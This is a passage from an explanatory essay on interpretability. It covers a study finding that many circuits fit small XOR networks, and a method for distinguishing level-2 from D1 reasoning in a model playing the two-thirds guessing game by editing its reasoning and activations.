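Even if a researcher finds internal activity that behaves exactly as a rule's intermediate steps should, another rule may fit the same network equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are many ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first.

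One search started from the network and looked for circuits, subsets of its units and connections that computed XOR perfectly without the rest. It found 85, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each as a series of logical steps. A second search started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where changing the activity had exactly the same effect as changing the algorithm's intermediate value. It found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

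In further networks, the median number of circuit interpretations grew from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number but still left more than one. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't single one out either. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that toy networks differ greatly from language models and that the problem might shrink with scale. However, they still found 3,209 valid circuits in part of a larger network that they trained to recognise handwritten digits.

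Looking inside a model narrows the candidate rules but may leave more than one. A researcher can reject a rule if she searches thoroughly and finds no internal activity that corresponds to its intermediate steps. Finding such activity is weaker evidence for the rule, because rival rules may also match what happens inside the model. Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only wants to predict or control a network could accept several explanations. Identifying which rule the model computes, however, requires narrowing them to one.

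### Separating two rules that give the same guess

The best remedy for a tie is still another diagnostic item, such as the two-person guessing games that separate level 2 from D1. But suppose a researcher is interested only in the group game, guessing two thirds of the average, where both types guess 22.2. The types reach that number by different steps:

| | Level 2 | D1 |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Unthinking players average 50 | No guess above 66.7 is worth making |
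| Expected average | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Guess | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| Guess after changing 50 to 60 | 26.7 | 22.2 |
| Guess after changing 66.7 to 80 | 22.2 | 26.7 |

Finding 33.3 in the model's reasoning or internal activity doesn't distinguish the two types, because both expect that average. They differ in their first step, so the researcher can count how often the model writes 50 or 66.7 unprompted, then change whichever number appears and let the model finish. If it usually writes 50, and changing this to 60 moves its guess to 26.7, level 2 better explains how it reached its answer.

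The model might change its guess in response to any number it is shown, so she also needs a control, such as inserting a ceiling of 80 into reasoning that began from 50. A level-2 player should ignore that ceiling. If both edits change the guess, she can't use the reasoning text to tell which rule the model follows.

She can then try the same change in the network's activity, which also works when the model answers without writing anything first. To do this she has to find where the model represents the average of 50, and the XOR results suggest that several places may fit. She can choose the place using some versions of the game and test it on others with a different range and a fraction other than two thirds, where an accidental match is less likely to hold. A self-report adds evidence only if it meets two conditions. It has to describe the first step, because "I expected an average of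 33" fits both types, and it has to predict the effects of the edits better than another model's description does.
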